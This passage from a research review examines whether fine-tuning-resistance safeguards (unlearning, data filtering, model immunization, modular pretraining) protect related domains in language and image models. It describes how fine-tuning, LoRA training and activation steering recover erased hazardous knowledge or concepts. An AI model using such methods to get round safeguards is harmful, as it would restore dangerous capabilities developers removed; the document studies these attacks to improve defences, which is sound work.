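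O'Brien and colleagues did check some neighbouring knowledge at release. The filtered models showed no overall loss on 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area, and the researchers also tested school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both tests because these subjects overlap with the hazardous questions. This exclusion is reasonable for measuring harmless knowledge, but it removes the subjects where spillover is most likely.

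Researchers could use existing models to test whether a biology filter makes chemistry harder to teach. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered models and an unfiltered one trained in the same way. Researchers could fine-tune them all on a harmless branch of chemistry and compare how fast they learn. The comparison would still lack a model protected directly on chemistry, which would require another round of pretraining.

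The experiment would also need to separate biology from chemistry carefully. According to Rinberg and colleagues, the topics of WMDP's biology questions include nerve agents and organophosphates, which are chemicals, so a filter meant for biology might also remove documents about them. Fine-tuning the model on those chemicals would then test direct protection, while fine-tuning it on, for instance, industrial polymers would be more likely to test whether protection carries over to chemistry.

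### The same facts in different languages

Languages are useful for studying related domains because the facts can stay the same while the words, and sometimes the script, change. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) used facts about 200 invented authors, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They translated the questions and answers from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on the facts in one language. To make it forget two of the invented authors, they trained it in one of the five languages to give answers such as "I don't know".

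The table shows how well the model answered questions about those two authors in the language it had learned the facts in. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over five choices of authors.

| Taught and tested in | Score before unlearning | Change after unlearning in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
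| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning worked well in the language used for it but much less well in others, where most changes were below 20 points even though the facts were identical. Facts taught in Chinese survived unlearning in every other language. This suggests that unlearning one technical subject may have little effect on related ones, which usually have much less in common than two translations of the same sentence.

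Spillover also depended on the direction. Unlearning in English lowered the score for facts taught in Turkish by 55 points, but unlearning in Turkish lowered the score for facts taught in English by only 16. A single number for the similarity of two domains could not describe the spillover in both directions, as was also the case with the image classifiers that forgot tigers or lions.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that spillover increases when languages share a family or a script, and is strongest when they share both, as English and German do. Their grid of results supports this only loosely, because unlearning in English affected facts taught in Turkish, which belongs to another family, at least as much as facts taught in German. They also report that forgetting spreads more from languages that are common in the pretraining data. English fits this pattern, but unlearning in Chinese lowered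 scores in the other languages by only 3 to 17 points.

A further test helps explain why forgetting spreads. The model that had learned the facts in English scored only 11 on questions asked and answered in German. When Xiang and colleagues asked the questions in German but told the model to answer in English, the score rose by 61 points. The model could evidently find the fact from a German question but had trouble stating it in German. Language pairs with larger gains also tended to show more spillover (rank correlation 0.60). A similar measure of whether questions in one domain give access to knowledge in another might be useful for technical subjects, though nobody has shown that it predicts fine-tuning resistance.

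Most of the knowledge was still in the model. Unlearning mainly changed the later layers, where the model turns retrieved knowledge into words. The researchers then compared activations before and after unlearning a different set of authors to find a direction associated with forgetting in general. Steering the model away from that direction recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in a Gemma model. Although they found the direction using only English questions, steering also restored some answers in the other languages.

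These recovery figures are upper limits, because the researchers tuned the strength of the steering on the forgotten facts themselves. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so the experiment doesn't measure how much fine-tuning the model would resist. The experiment does suggest that the forgetting in different languages had a common cause, and that reversing it in one language could reverse it in several. The model had learned these facts only in fine-tuning, and facts learned during pretraining might behave differently.

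### Recovery through related material

A model that has been made to forget a subject may also regain it after training on related material that the developer permits. The training might disable the suppression and expose knowledge that was still in the weights, or it might teach concepts from which the model can work out the missing facts. Rinberg and colleagues cite an earlier argument for the second possibility, that a model can rebuild a removed ability by combining harmless pieces of knowledge. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove those pieces too.

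The first effect doesn't require related material. As described earlier, O'Brien and colleagues undid circuit breaking with Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Glarou and Jaggi found the same kind of recovery between two related subjects. They fine-tuned their 521-million-weight models on medical papers until each could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They then compared each model's loss on medical and biology questions with the unfiltered model's. The figures below come from the final version of each model, so they differ slightly from those above, which are averages over several late versions.

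| Safeguard | Medical tokens used | Extra loss, medical questions: before | After | Extra loss, biology questions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.12 million | 1.37 | 1.54 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Filtering and RMU | 0.16 million | 5.35 | 1.63 | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| Filtering and suppression | 1.58 million | 5.33 | 2.32 | 0.80 | 1.18 |

RMU had made the filtered model much worse at medicine and somewhat worse at biology. About four steps of training on medical papers removed nearly all of this damage in both subjects, returning the model to roughly the level it would have had with filtering alone. Four steps are far too few to teach either subject, so the training must have undone RMU's changes, including their spillover into biology.

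With suppression during pretraining, by contrast, some of the extra loss on medical questions remained, and the loss on biology questions rose during the attack. The loss on general questions also rose, from 0.28 to 0.71, so the longer training on medical papers had probably made the model forget other things.

When Glarou and Jaggi trained the model on restricted medicine, it also recovered knowledge of permitted biology. They did not test whether training on biology would recover medicine, but this is plausible because their training undid RMU's changes in both subjects together.

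Related training can raise a model's scores without restoring its knowledge. Even training on O'Brien and colleagues' deliberately false biology documents often raised scores. To show that knowledge has returned, a tester would need questions that a model can't answer by recognizing familiar terms.

Filtering should resist the first kind of recovery, because there is little suppressed knowledge to expose. The second kind is harder to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues' test with unrelated articles doesn't show what would happen if someone trained a filtered model on permitted biology, such as university textbooks. The model might still lack the hazardous facts but learn them faster later, because it would already have the concepts. A hospital or university that fine-tuned the model for its own work could unintentionally weaken the safeguard this way.

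## Evidence from image generators

To train a diffusion model, a program mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The picture is almost intact when α_t is near 1 and almost entirely noise when α_t is near 0. The network predicts the added noise, ε, from the noisy image, and the loss is the mean squared error of that prediction. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts.

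Text-to-image models, such as the open-weight Stable Diffusion, also take a written prompt. Cross-attention layers connect the words to the image, and many safeguards change these layers. Fine-tuning applies the same loss to a small set of new pictures with prompts. DreamBooth, for example, can tie an unused word to a few photographs of someone's dog so that the model can draw that dog on a beach. Textual Inversion learns only a meaning for the new word and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Attackers can also use LoRA, as they can with language models.

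### Two sets of faces

Deng and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They then used SOPHON, a method that simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, to make the model hard to fine-tune on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 pictures of celebrities. The table gives the model's error on CelebA.

| Model | At release | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 15 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
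| Trained from scratch on CelebA | – | 0.614 | 0.511 | 0.483 |
| Unprotected | 0.477 | 0.457 | 0.449 | 0.445 |
| Protected with SOPHON | 0.990 | 0.913 | 0.892 | 0.750 |

After 20 epochs the protected model's error was 0.705, against 0.479 for training from scratch. A network that always predicted zero noise would score about 1, so at release the protected model predicted almost none of the noise in face images. Its error on CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.478 to 0.500. But its error on faces was still falling when the attack ended, so the experiment doesn't show how much longer an attacker would have needed.

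The researchers also protected a model against fine-tuning on FFHQ, another set of faces with more variety in age, ethnicity and background. They report, only in a graph, that fine-tuning this model on FFHQ again did worse than training from scratch. Fine-tuning the CelebA-protected model on FFHQ would test whether the protection carries over, but Deng and colleagues don't report doing this, and it isn't clear whether anyone has done it since.

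That test would need a harmless control, such as fine-tuning the CelebA-protected model on pictures of bedrooms. Before any training on CelebA, the unprotected model had an error of 0.477 on it, slightly lower than that of a model trained on CelebA from scratch for 20 epochs, so removing noise from faces must be much like removing it from other photographs. If the protected model was slow to learn FFHQ, it might therefore have lost the ability to remove noise from anything except CIFAR-100 pictures, and the control would help to check this.

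### Immunizing against one artist

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, applied a similar idea to Stable Diffusion. Their objective has two levels:

maximize over θ: L(x₁, c; θ, φ*), where φ* minimizes L(x₂, c; θ, φ) over φ

Here c is the concept to block, x₁ and x₂ are separate samples of its pictures, θ is the released weights, and φ is the weights that the attacker trains. The lower level simulates the attack by finding the φ that best reproduces the concept. The upper level then changes θ so that even this φ reproduces the concept poorly. To save computation, IMMA takes one attack step per round, continues from the previous round's φ, and changes only the cross-attention layers of θ.

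In one experiment, Zheng and Yeh erased an object such as a parachute from the model, then tried to reteach it with LoRA and 20 pictures. Averaged over ten objects, a classifier recognized the object in 45.5% of the generated pictures without IMMA's protection and 2.2% with it. But recognition of the other nine objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3%. This is spillover, because the researchers did not try to teach the protected model those nine.

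In their next paper, *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024), they tested carry-over directly. They used IMMA to immunize a model against relearning Van Gogh's style, then tried to teach it the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso. IMMA protected only against Van Gogh's. The paper shows this in a graph without giving the numbers, so the result is hard to weigh, but it suggests that a developer who protects one painter's style can't assume that others are protected.

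Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, found that IMMA could impede learning of an unrelated object. When they immunized a model against a toy tortoise and then fine-tuned it on photographs of a bass guitar, its pictures of the guitar were clearly worse than those from an unprotected model. Tests with 26 objects showed the same tendency. By contrast, a model immunized against Van Gogh could still learn Monet. The experiments differ in several ways, including the kind of concept, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, neither suggests that IMMA's protection spreads to a concept because it is related to the protected one.

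Zheng and Yeh did fine-tune IMMA models on other personal items, but their measure can't rule out this kind of damage. They compared pictures from fine-tuned models with and without IMMA and calculated

(M_other − M_target) / M_other

where M is the similarity between the two models' pictures, either for other items or for the protected one. The result was positive for all ten items they protected. But the measure is 0.5 if the similarities are 0.8 and 0.4, and also 0.5 if they are 0.4 and 0.2. In the second case, IMMA would have greatly changed what the model learns about harmless items.

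GIFT is designed to limit the damage by alternating ordinary training on safe pictures with steps that raise the loss on harmful ones and turn their activations into noise, as RepNoise does. GIFT models learned safe concepts better than IMMA models but resisted harmful fine-tuning somewhat less. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT may still degrade safe pictures that look like unsafe ones.

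### Protecting several concepts together

If protection doesn't spread from Van Gogh to Monet, a developer has to protect against both. IMMA can be run on one concept after another, but Zheng and Yeh found that this increasingly harmed other concepts. Their newer method, MIMA, handles a group of concepts at once:

maximize over θ: Σ L(x_n, c_n; Merge(θ′₁, …, θ′_N))

For each of the N concepts, the program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for one step, giving weights θ′_n. It then merges the copies into one model. For the parts of the cross-attention layers that read the prompt, it looks for weights that respond to each concept as that concept's copy does, but whose responses to other prompts change little. It averages the copies' remaining weights. Finally, it changes the original weights θ to raise the merged model's loss on all the concepts.

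The next table shows the average percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the right object, for each of three groups of three objects. Zheng and Yeh had first erased the objects with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which edits the cross-attention weights so that a concept's name produces a picture of something else.

| Model | Protected objects, after LoRA | Seven other objects, no fine-tuning on them |
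|---|---|---|
| Erased only | 39.0 | 81.7 |
| IMMA trained on all three objects together | 15.6 | 83.9 |
| MIMA | 1.4 | 77.1 |

Before the fine-tuning attack, the model with three objects erased produced them only 1.9% of the time. After the attack, MIMA kept the rate near that level, but IMMA trained on pooled pictures of all three objects did not. A method that protects one concept may therefore fail to protect three, even when it has data for each.

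These models would also allow a better test of carry-over. One MIMA model covers Van Gogh and Monet, and another covers Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso. Fine-tuning both models and an unprotected one on Picasso would give the three scores needed to calculate a carry-over share, with the second model's score showing the effect of direct protection. In the published results for artists, Zheng and Yeh attacked each model only with the artists it covered.

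### What erasing a concept does to related ones

Most of the evidence on related concepts comes from concept erasure, a form of unlearning that stops a model from drawing something when a prompt names it. Researchers usually test erased models by prompting them for related pictures, without fine-tuning them first, so the results show how erasing one concept affects related ones.

In *EraseBench*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested five erasure methods with more than 100 concepts. For instance, after erasing "cat", they requested pictures of a kitten or a tabby, which they count as synonyms, and of similar animals such as a tiger. They also tested artists with similar styles, members of the same category (guppies after erasing goldfish) and things people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon. The table gives the percentage of pictures that CLIP, a model that matches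 images with text, recognized as the requested concept.

| Method | Erased object | Synonyms | Similar objects | Similar artists | Same category | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 92.1 | 88.5 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 65.1 | 70.6 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 57.5 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
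| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 60.1 | 64.6 |

UCE caused the least spillover but was the worst at erasing the target. The other four methods damaged every kind of related concept, including pairs that look quite different, such as the sun and moon. They badly damaged the styles of similar artists, especially Receler and AdvUnlearn. But IMMA's defence against learning Van Gogh's style did not stop a model from learning Monet's, so here too, damage at release may be a poor guide to how well a model resists fine-tuning.

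Erasure can also miss other names for its target. With every method, the model drew kittens and other "synonyms" more often than the erased object. However, *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that UCE and ESD effectively erased closer synonyms, such as "trash truck" for "garbage truck", but also damaged synonyms of concepts that the developer wanted to keep. The results may differ partly because of the words tested, since a kitten is a particular kind of cat, while "trash truck" means the same thing as "garbage truck".

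Broader categories are harder to erase, and erasure can also damage concepts outside the target. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, erased categories such as "vehicle" and then asked for members such as "car" and "red car". The members still appeared in more than 80% of cases across six categories. In their tests overall, CLIP's recognition of concepts outside the erased set fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, depending on the method, and the concepts closest to the target lost the most.

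Erasing a category's members one after another removed the category better than erasing only its name or erasing all the members at once. This may help a developer who can list the members, but repeated runs of IMMA caused damage, so someone would have to check how repeated erasure affects everything else the model generates.

### Erased concepts that return

Fine-tuning on permitted pictures can bring back an erased concept. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased a set of celebrities from Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities, and then prompted it for the erased ones. They repeated the test with objects, erasing cars, ships and birds. The table gives the share of generated pictures that a classifier recognized as the erased person or object.

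| Erasure method | Celebrities: before fine-tuning | Celebrities: after | Objects: before fine-tuning | Objects: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 | 0.950 | 0.192 | 0.990 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 | 0.693 | 0.002 | 0.995 |
| MACE | 0.042 | 0.391 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| UCE | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

In this experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on B and then tested its ability in A, the protected domain, so the experiment measures neither spillover nor carry-over.

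UCE held up well in these tests, perhaps because it redirects a celebrity's name to something general such as "a person". But the figure for objects that Zheng and Yeh erased with UCE rose from 1.9% to 39.0% after LoRA training on pictures of those objects. An erasure can apparently survive training on other subjects and still offer little resistance to training on the erased subject. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) also reports that direct fine-tuning with DreamBooth brings erased concepts back, and concludes that erasure often leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

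To explain why concepts return, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a simplified linear diffusion model. They derive a lower limit on how strongly fine-tuning pushes the weights back towards an erased concept:

‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2 · √(1 − α_t) · √γ

P_C projects the gradient ∇L onto the erased concept's directions, and γ measures how much those directions overlap with those of the fine-tuning data. Curvature also matters, as in the condition-number theory, because a small gradient can move the weights a long way where the loss is fairly flat.

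They conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable. But their linear model doesn't identify which fine-tuning data are dangerous. Every training picture contains added noise in all directions, including those of the erased concept. The same equations imply that, after complete erasure, this noise alone produces a gradient in those directions, even if the pictures have nothing to do with the concept. The model therefore can't explain why related pictures would restore a concept faster than unrelated ones, if they do.

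### Building a restricted subject from permitted parts

An image generator can combine things it has never seen together. Saha and colleagues used prompts that name one of 79 objects and can add one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. These 88 parts give 5,056 descriptions, so erasing descriptions one at a time would take a developer far more work than learning the parts takes a model. Some methods that erased "bird" still let the model draw a "red bird".

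Fine-tuning can teach a model a new concept, which it can then combine with concepts it already has. Abdalla and colleagues fine-tuned a model from which ESD had erased Van Gogh's style, using 20 generated paintings. By step 100 it could paint a cat in that style, although none of those paintings showed a cat. When GIFT protected the model, it eventually began to copy the training paintings but still couldn't apply the style to a cat. A safeguard can therefore make a new concept harder to combine with others even when it doesn't fully stop the model from memorizing examples.

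Suppose a developer wants to prevent fake compromising pictures of real people. The face may come from ordinary portraits and the scene from material that is legal by itself. The harm comes from combining them. If the developer builds a safeguard using only finished fakes, an attacker can fine-tune the model on portraits and ask it to add the scene. Blocking fine-tuning on all portraits would prevent this, but it would also stop families from using the model with their own photographs. Removing the model's ability to generate such scenes would protect everyone, provided that an attacker can't easily teach it to generate them again.

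None of these experiments tested whether a model immunized against a restricted subject could still assemble it in this way. A tester could check by fine-tuning the immunized model on each permitted part separately, then on all of them together, and asking for the combination each time. If the model could still learn the parts and join them, protection against the finished pictures would be of little use.

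## Choosing which domains to protect directly

A developer that can get good data for only a few of its restricted domains could protect one domain in each related group and rely on that protection carrying over to the others. But permitted subjects often use the same features that the restricted domains share. Dangerous virology, dangerous bacteriology and vaccine research all draw on molecular biology, so a safeguard broad enough to slow fine-tuning on the first two may also slow it on the third. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, acknowledge that when unwanted and wanted abilities overlap a lot, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method".

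### What happens when a model keeps subjects apart

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested how much this overlap matters. They kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and changed only how the model was trained. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia, and set aside about 2% of the weights in every layer for biology. In the training they varied, biology articles could change only those weights, and the researchers switched those weights off for a tenth of the other articles. Each model was trained this way for a different share of its training: none, the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, or all of it. The longer a model was trained this way, the further its activations for biology moved from those for other subjects.

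The researchers then made each model forget biology and compared the damage to other subjects once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With RMU and with a form of gradient ascent, the most separated models suffered about a quarter as much damage as the untreated model. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values while training on permitted text, the damage was only about 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped. More separation went with less damage under all three methods, though the treatment may also have changed the models in other ways.

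A separate test group consisted of articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment that were not used in the unlearning. Gradient ascent again damaged knowledge of these subjects about a quarter as much in the separated models, while RMU showed no clear pattern.

If biology and chemistry share fewer features, suppressing biology should also do less to slow someone who fine-tunes the model on chemistry. The separation that makes a safeguard cleaner would then also reduce the protection it gives to related domains. This is only an inference, because Wybitul and colleagues did not fine-tune their models after the unlearning. Fine-tuning all six models on chemistry, with and without the biology unlearning, would show whether the delay shrinks as separation grows. If Glarou and Jaggi are right that large models separate subjects earlier in training, the result would matter most for those models.

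### A little data for every domain

The easiest way to avoid relying on protection carrying over between domains is to collect a small sample of data from each one. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, used the unlearning method RMU to make a model with 7 billion weights forget hazardous biology. Training on the full dataset reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 65% to 31%. Training on a random 5% of the data, with more passes through it, reduced accuracy to 28%, and general knowledge was nearly the same. Training on only the keywords from the sample produced most of the effect.

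But unlearning with only a small sample may make a model less resistant to fine-tuning. The researchers took models unlearned with another method, NPO, and fine-tuned them on 600 examples of school mathematics or news. In some of these tests, the models unlearned with only a sample recovered the hazardous biology faster and more fully. The keyword result also gives reason to doubt that such a safeguard would protect a neighbouring domain with a different vocabulary.

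A developer can also have a language model write the data. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini only the name of a domain. The model divided the domain into ten subdomains, listed points to cover for readers from primary school to PhD level, and wrote 4,000 short textbook chapters. The researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences. The table compares the results of using RMU with this text and with the expert-selected WMDP data. Scores are percentages of questions answered correctly before any fine-tuning.

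| Model | Unlearning data | Hazardous biology | College biology | College medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | none | 67.5 | 72.9 | 57.8 |
| Mistral 7B | expert-selected | 30.9 | 60.4 | 44.3 |
| Mistral 7B | generated | 30.9 | 66.0 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 71.0 | 74.3 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | expert-selected | 27.8 | 72.7 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | generated | 49.2 | 72.7 | 56.8 |

On Mistral, the generated text removed as much hazardous biology knowledge as the expert data and did less damage to ordinary knowledge of biology and medicine. On Llama 3, it removed only about half as much. A developer therefore has to test generated data on its own model.

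Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini select relevant passages from general collections of text. After circuit breaking with these passages, Mistral still scored 37.5% on the hazardous questions but fell to 25% on college biology, the score expected from guessing, so data selected this way can evidently damage the permitted subject more than the restricted one.

### Filtering a wider field

A developer who is training a model from scratch can remove whole neighbouring fields from the training data as well as the restricted domain. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured what this adds by testing two filters. One removed only biology articles from Wikipedia, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The paper compared both filters, on the same size of model, with the method it introduced, which Wybitul and colleagues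 later used to separate biology.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 85 million tokens of biology after the narrow filter and 92 million after the wide one, so also removing three neighbouring fields increased resistance to fine-tuning by only about 8%. Part of that gain may have come from removing more biology, because articles in those fields contain some biology that the narrow filter missed.

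This is about as close as the filtering experiments come to testing whether removing related fields from the training data slows the learning of a restricted one. It suggests that removing them adds little protection once the restricted domain itself has been removed. However, the model was small and the test measured how well it predicted text. Training on chemistry might matter more for learning to solve hard biology problems. The wide filter also disproportionately reduced the model's performance in the neighbouring fields.

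A developer using suppression during pretraining (DETER) faces a similar choice about how broadly to select the text to suppress. Glarou and Jaggi note that a narrow selection may miss some subdomains and a broad one may include more permitted material, but they did not compare the two.

### Selecting individual tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that, for the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering whole documents. They tested models with 521 million weights, varying the share of text filtered from 3% to 50%. A small classifier identifies the medical tokens using the text on both sides of each one, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

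In their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, token filtering also had a much stronger effect on medicine than document filtering did. The token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. They found that an attacker needed roughly nine times as much medical text to undo token filtering as to undo document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of only about two in a smaller model with different filter settings, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

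Because token filtering is more precise, it may also protect related domains less. A developer can lower the classifier's threshold to remove more tokens, but Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filtering made the models worse at everything.

Filtering out a wide field also makes it harder to have the model later refuse questions about one part of the field and answer questions about another, because the model may not recognize the difference. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model could, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

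### Protecting several domains at once

If protecting one domain doesn't reliably protect related ones, the developer has to protect more domains directly, and the safeguards might interfere with one another. The best evidence that they don't have to interfere comes from GRAM, a method Roland and colleagues introduced. GRAM gives a language model a large core and a small extra module for each restricted domain. Text from a domain always updates that domain's module but only sometimes updates the core. The developer can then delete modules before releasing the model.

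The researchers tested GRAM on a model with 800 million weights and four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and Lisp code. GRAM removed abilities about as well as training a separate filtered model for each combination of domains they tested, using a fifth of the compute. The removal also held up better than unlearning when they fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed domain.

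In a smaller experiment with children's stories, removal became only modestly weaker when the number of protected topics rose from 4 to 20. The total amount of text on protected topics stayed the same, so each topic had less text, which could explain some of the weakening. Story topics are also easier to learn than technical subjects.

GRAM may avoid interference because its modules are separate. Methods that combine all the domains in one objective can do worse. For example, IMMA's protection weakened when its developers trained it on three objects together.

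GRAM also works better than filtering when the developer has missed some of the restricted text. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the GRAM model predicted text from the removed domains as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. Once the virology module has been trained on labelled virology text, unlabelled virology text seems to change mostly that module too. Unlabelled text from a related domain might also change mostly that module, so deleting it would give the related domain some protection. But knowledge of vaccine research might end up in the module as well, and the developer would delete that too.

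### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has built a virology safeguard and wants to know whether three other restricted domains (bacteriology, toxic chemistry and network intrusion) need their own data.

The developer first compares the activations that text from each domain produces, on a scale from 0 to 1. This helps the developer decide what to test first, but it can't replace testing. Rankings based on text alone can also be badly wrong. In Rinberg and colleagues' ranking of Wikipedia articles, the two articles closest to Agent Orange are about an album of that name and a food dye.

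The developer then fine-tunes small versions of the model on harmless text from each domain and counts the steps they need to reach a set score. The data for the directly protected versions comes from generated textbooks, and the attack text comes from other sources. The developer also tests immunology, which it wants hospitals to be able to use, and contract law as a harmless control.

| Fine-tuned on | Similarity to virology | Steps: no safeguard | Steps: virology safeguard | Steps: own safeguard |
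|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteriology | 0.8 | 200 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Toxic chemistry | 0.7 | 200 | 320 | 1,800 |
| Network intrusion | 0.1 | 200 | 300 | 1,900 |
| Immunology (permitted) | 0.8 | 200 | 900 | – |
| Contract law (control) | 0.1 | 200 | 300 | – |

Fine-tuning the model on contract law takes 1.5 times as many steps with the virology safeguard as without it, so the safeguard has made the model somewhat harder to train on anything. This general slowdown accounts for all of the delay in network intrusion and nearly all of it in toxic chemistry. Protecting each of these two domains therefore requires its own data, even though chemistry looked almost as similar to virology as bacteriology did.

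Fine-tuning on bacteriology takes eight times as many steps, which is most of what direct protection would achieve. If nobody needed to fine-tune the model on immunology, the developer could rely on carry-over to protect bacteriology for now and spend its money on the other two domains. But immunology takes 4.5 times as many steps, which is too slow for the hospitals. The developer therefore adds immunology to the retain data, rebuilds the safeguard and repeats the test. Immunology now takes 320 steps, but bacteriology takes only 700. Keeping immunology easy to fine-tune has removed most of the carry-over to bacteriology, so bacteriology needs its own data as well.

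After adding the new domains, the developer should run the whole test again, including virology, in case the safeguards interfere.

### Claiming coverage of a domain left out of training

A small test like this is enough to decide where to spend money. A public claim that a safeguard covers a domain that wasn't used to build it needs stronger evidence. The developer should start by testing the full-sized model it intends to release. These tests should use attack data from several sources, since RepNoise failed against HEX-PHI, a set of questions similar to those used to build RepNoise. The developer should report the strongest attack it found, with the same comparisons as in the small test.

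The attacks should also run for longer than any that the developer used to design the safeguard. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who trains only briefly or changes the weights only slightly. They repeat advice from earlier research on attacks against AI models to double the number of attack steps and check whether the attack succeeds more often. With enough steps it probably will, so the developer should state how much fine-tuning it takes to break the safeguard, for example "at least five times as much fine-tuning as an unprotected model in every attack we tried".

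All of this supports claims of protection only in domains that someone has attacked. To claim protection in an untested domain, a developer would need a way to predict whether protection carries over, perhaps from the similarity of activations. The developer would also have to show that the predictions were right for many held-out pairs of domains, including pairs where protection failed to carry over. No measure of relatedness appears to have passed such a test.
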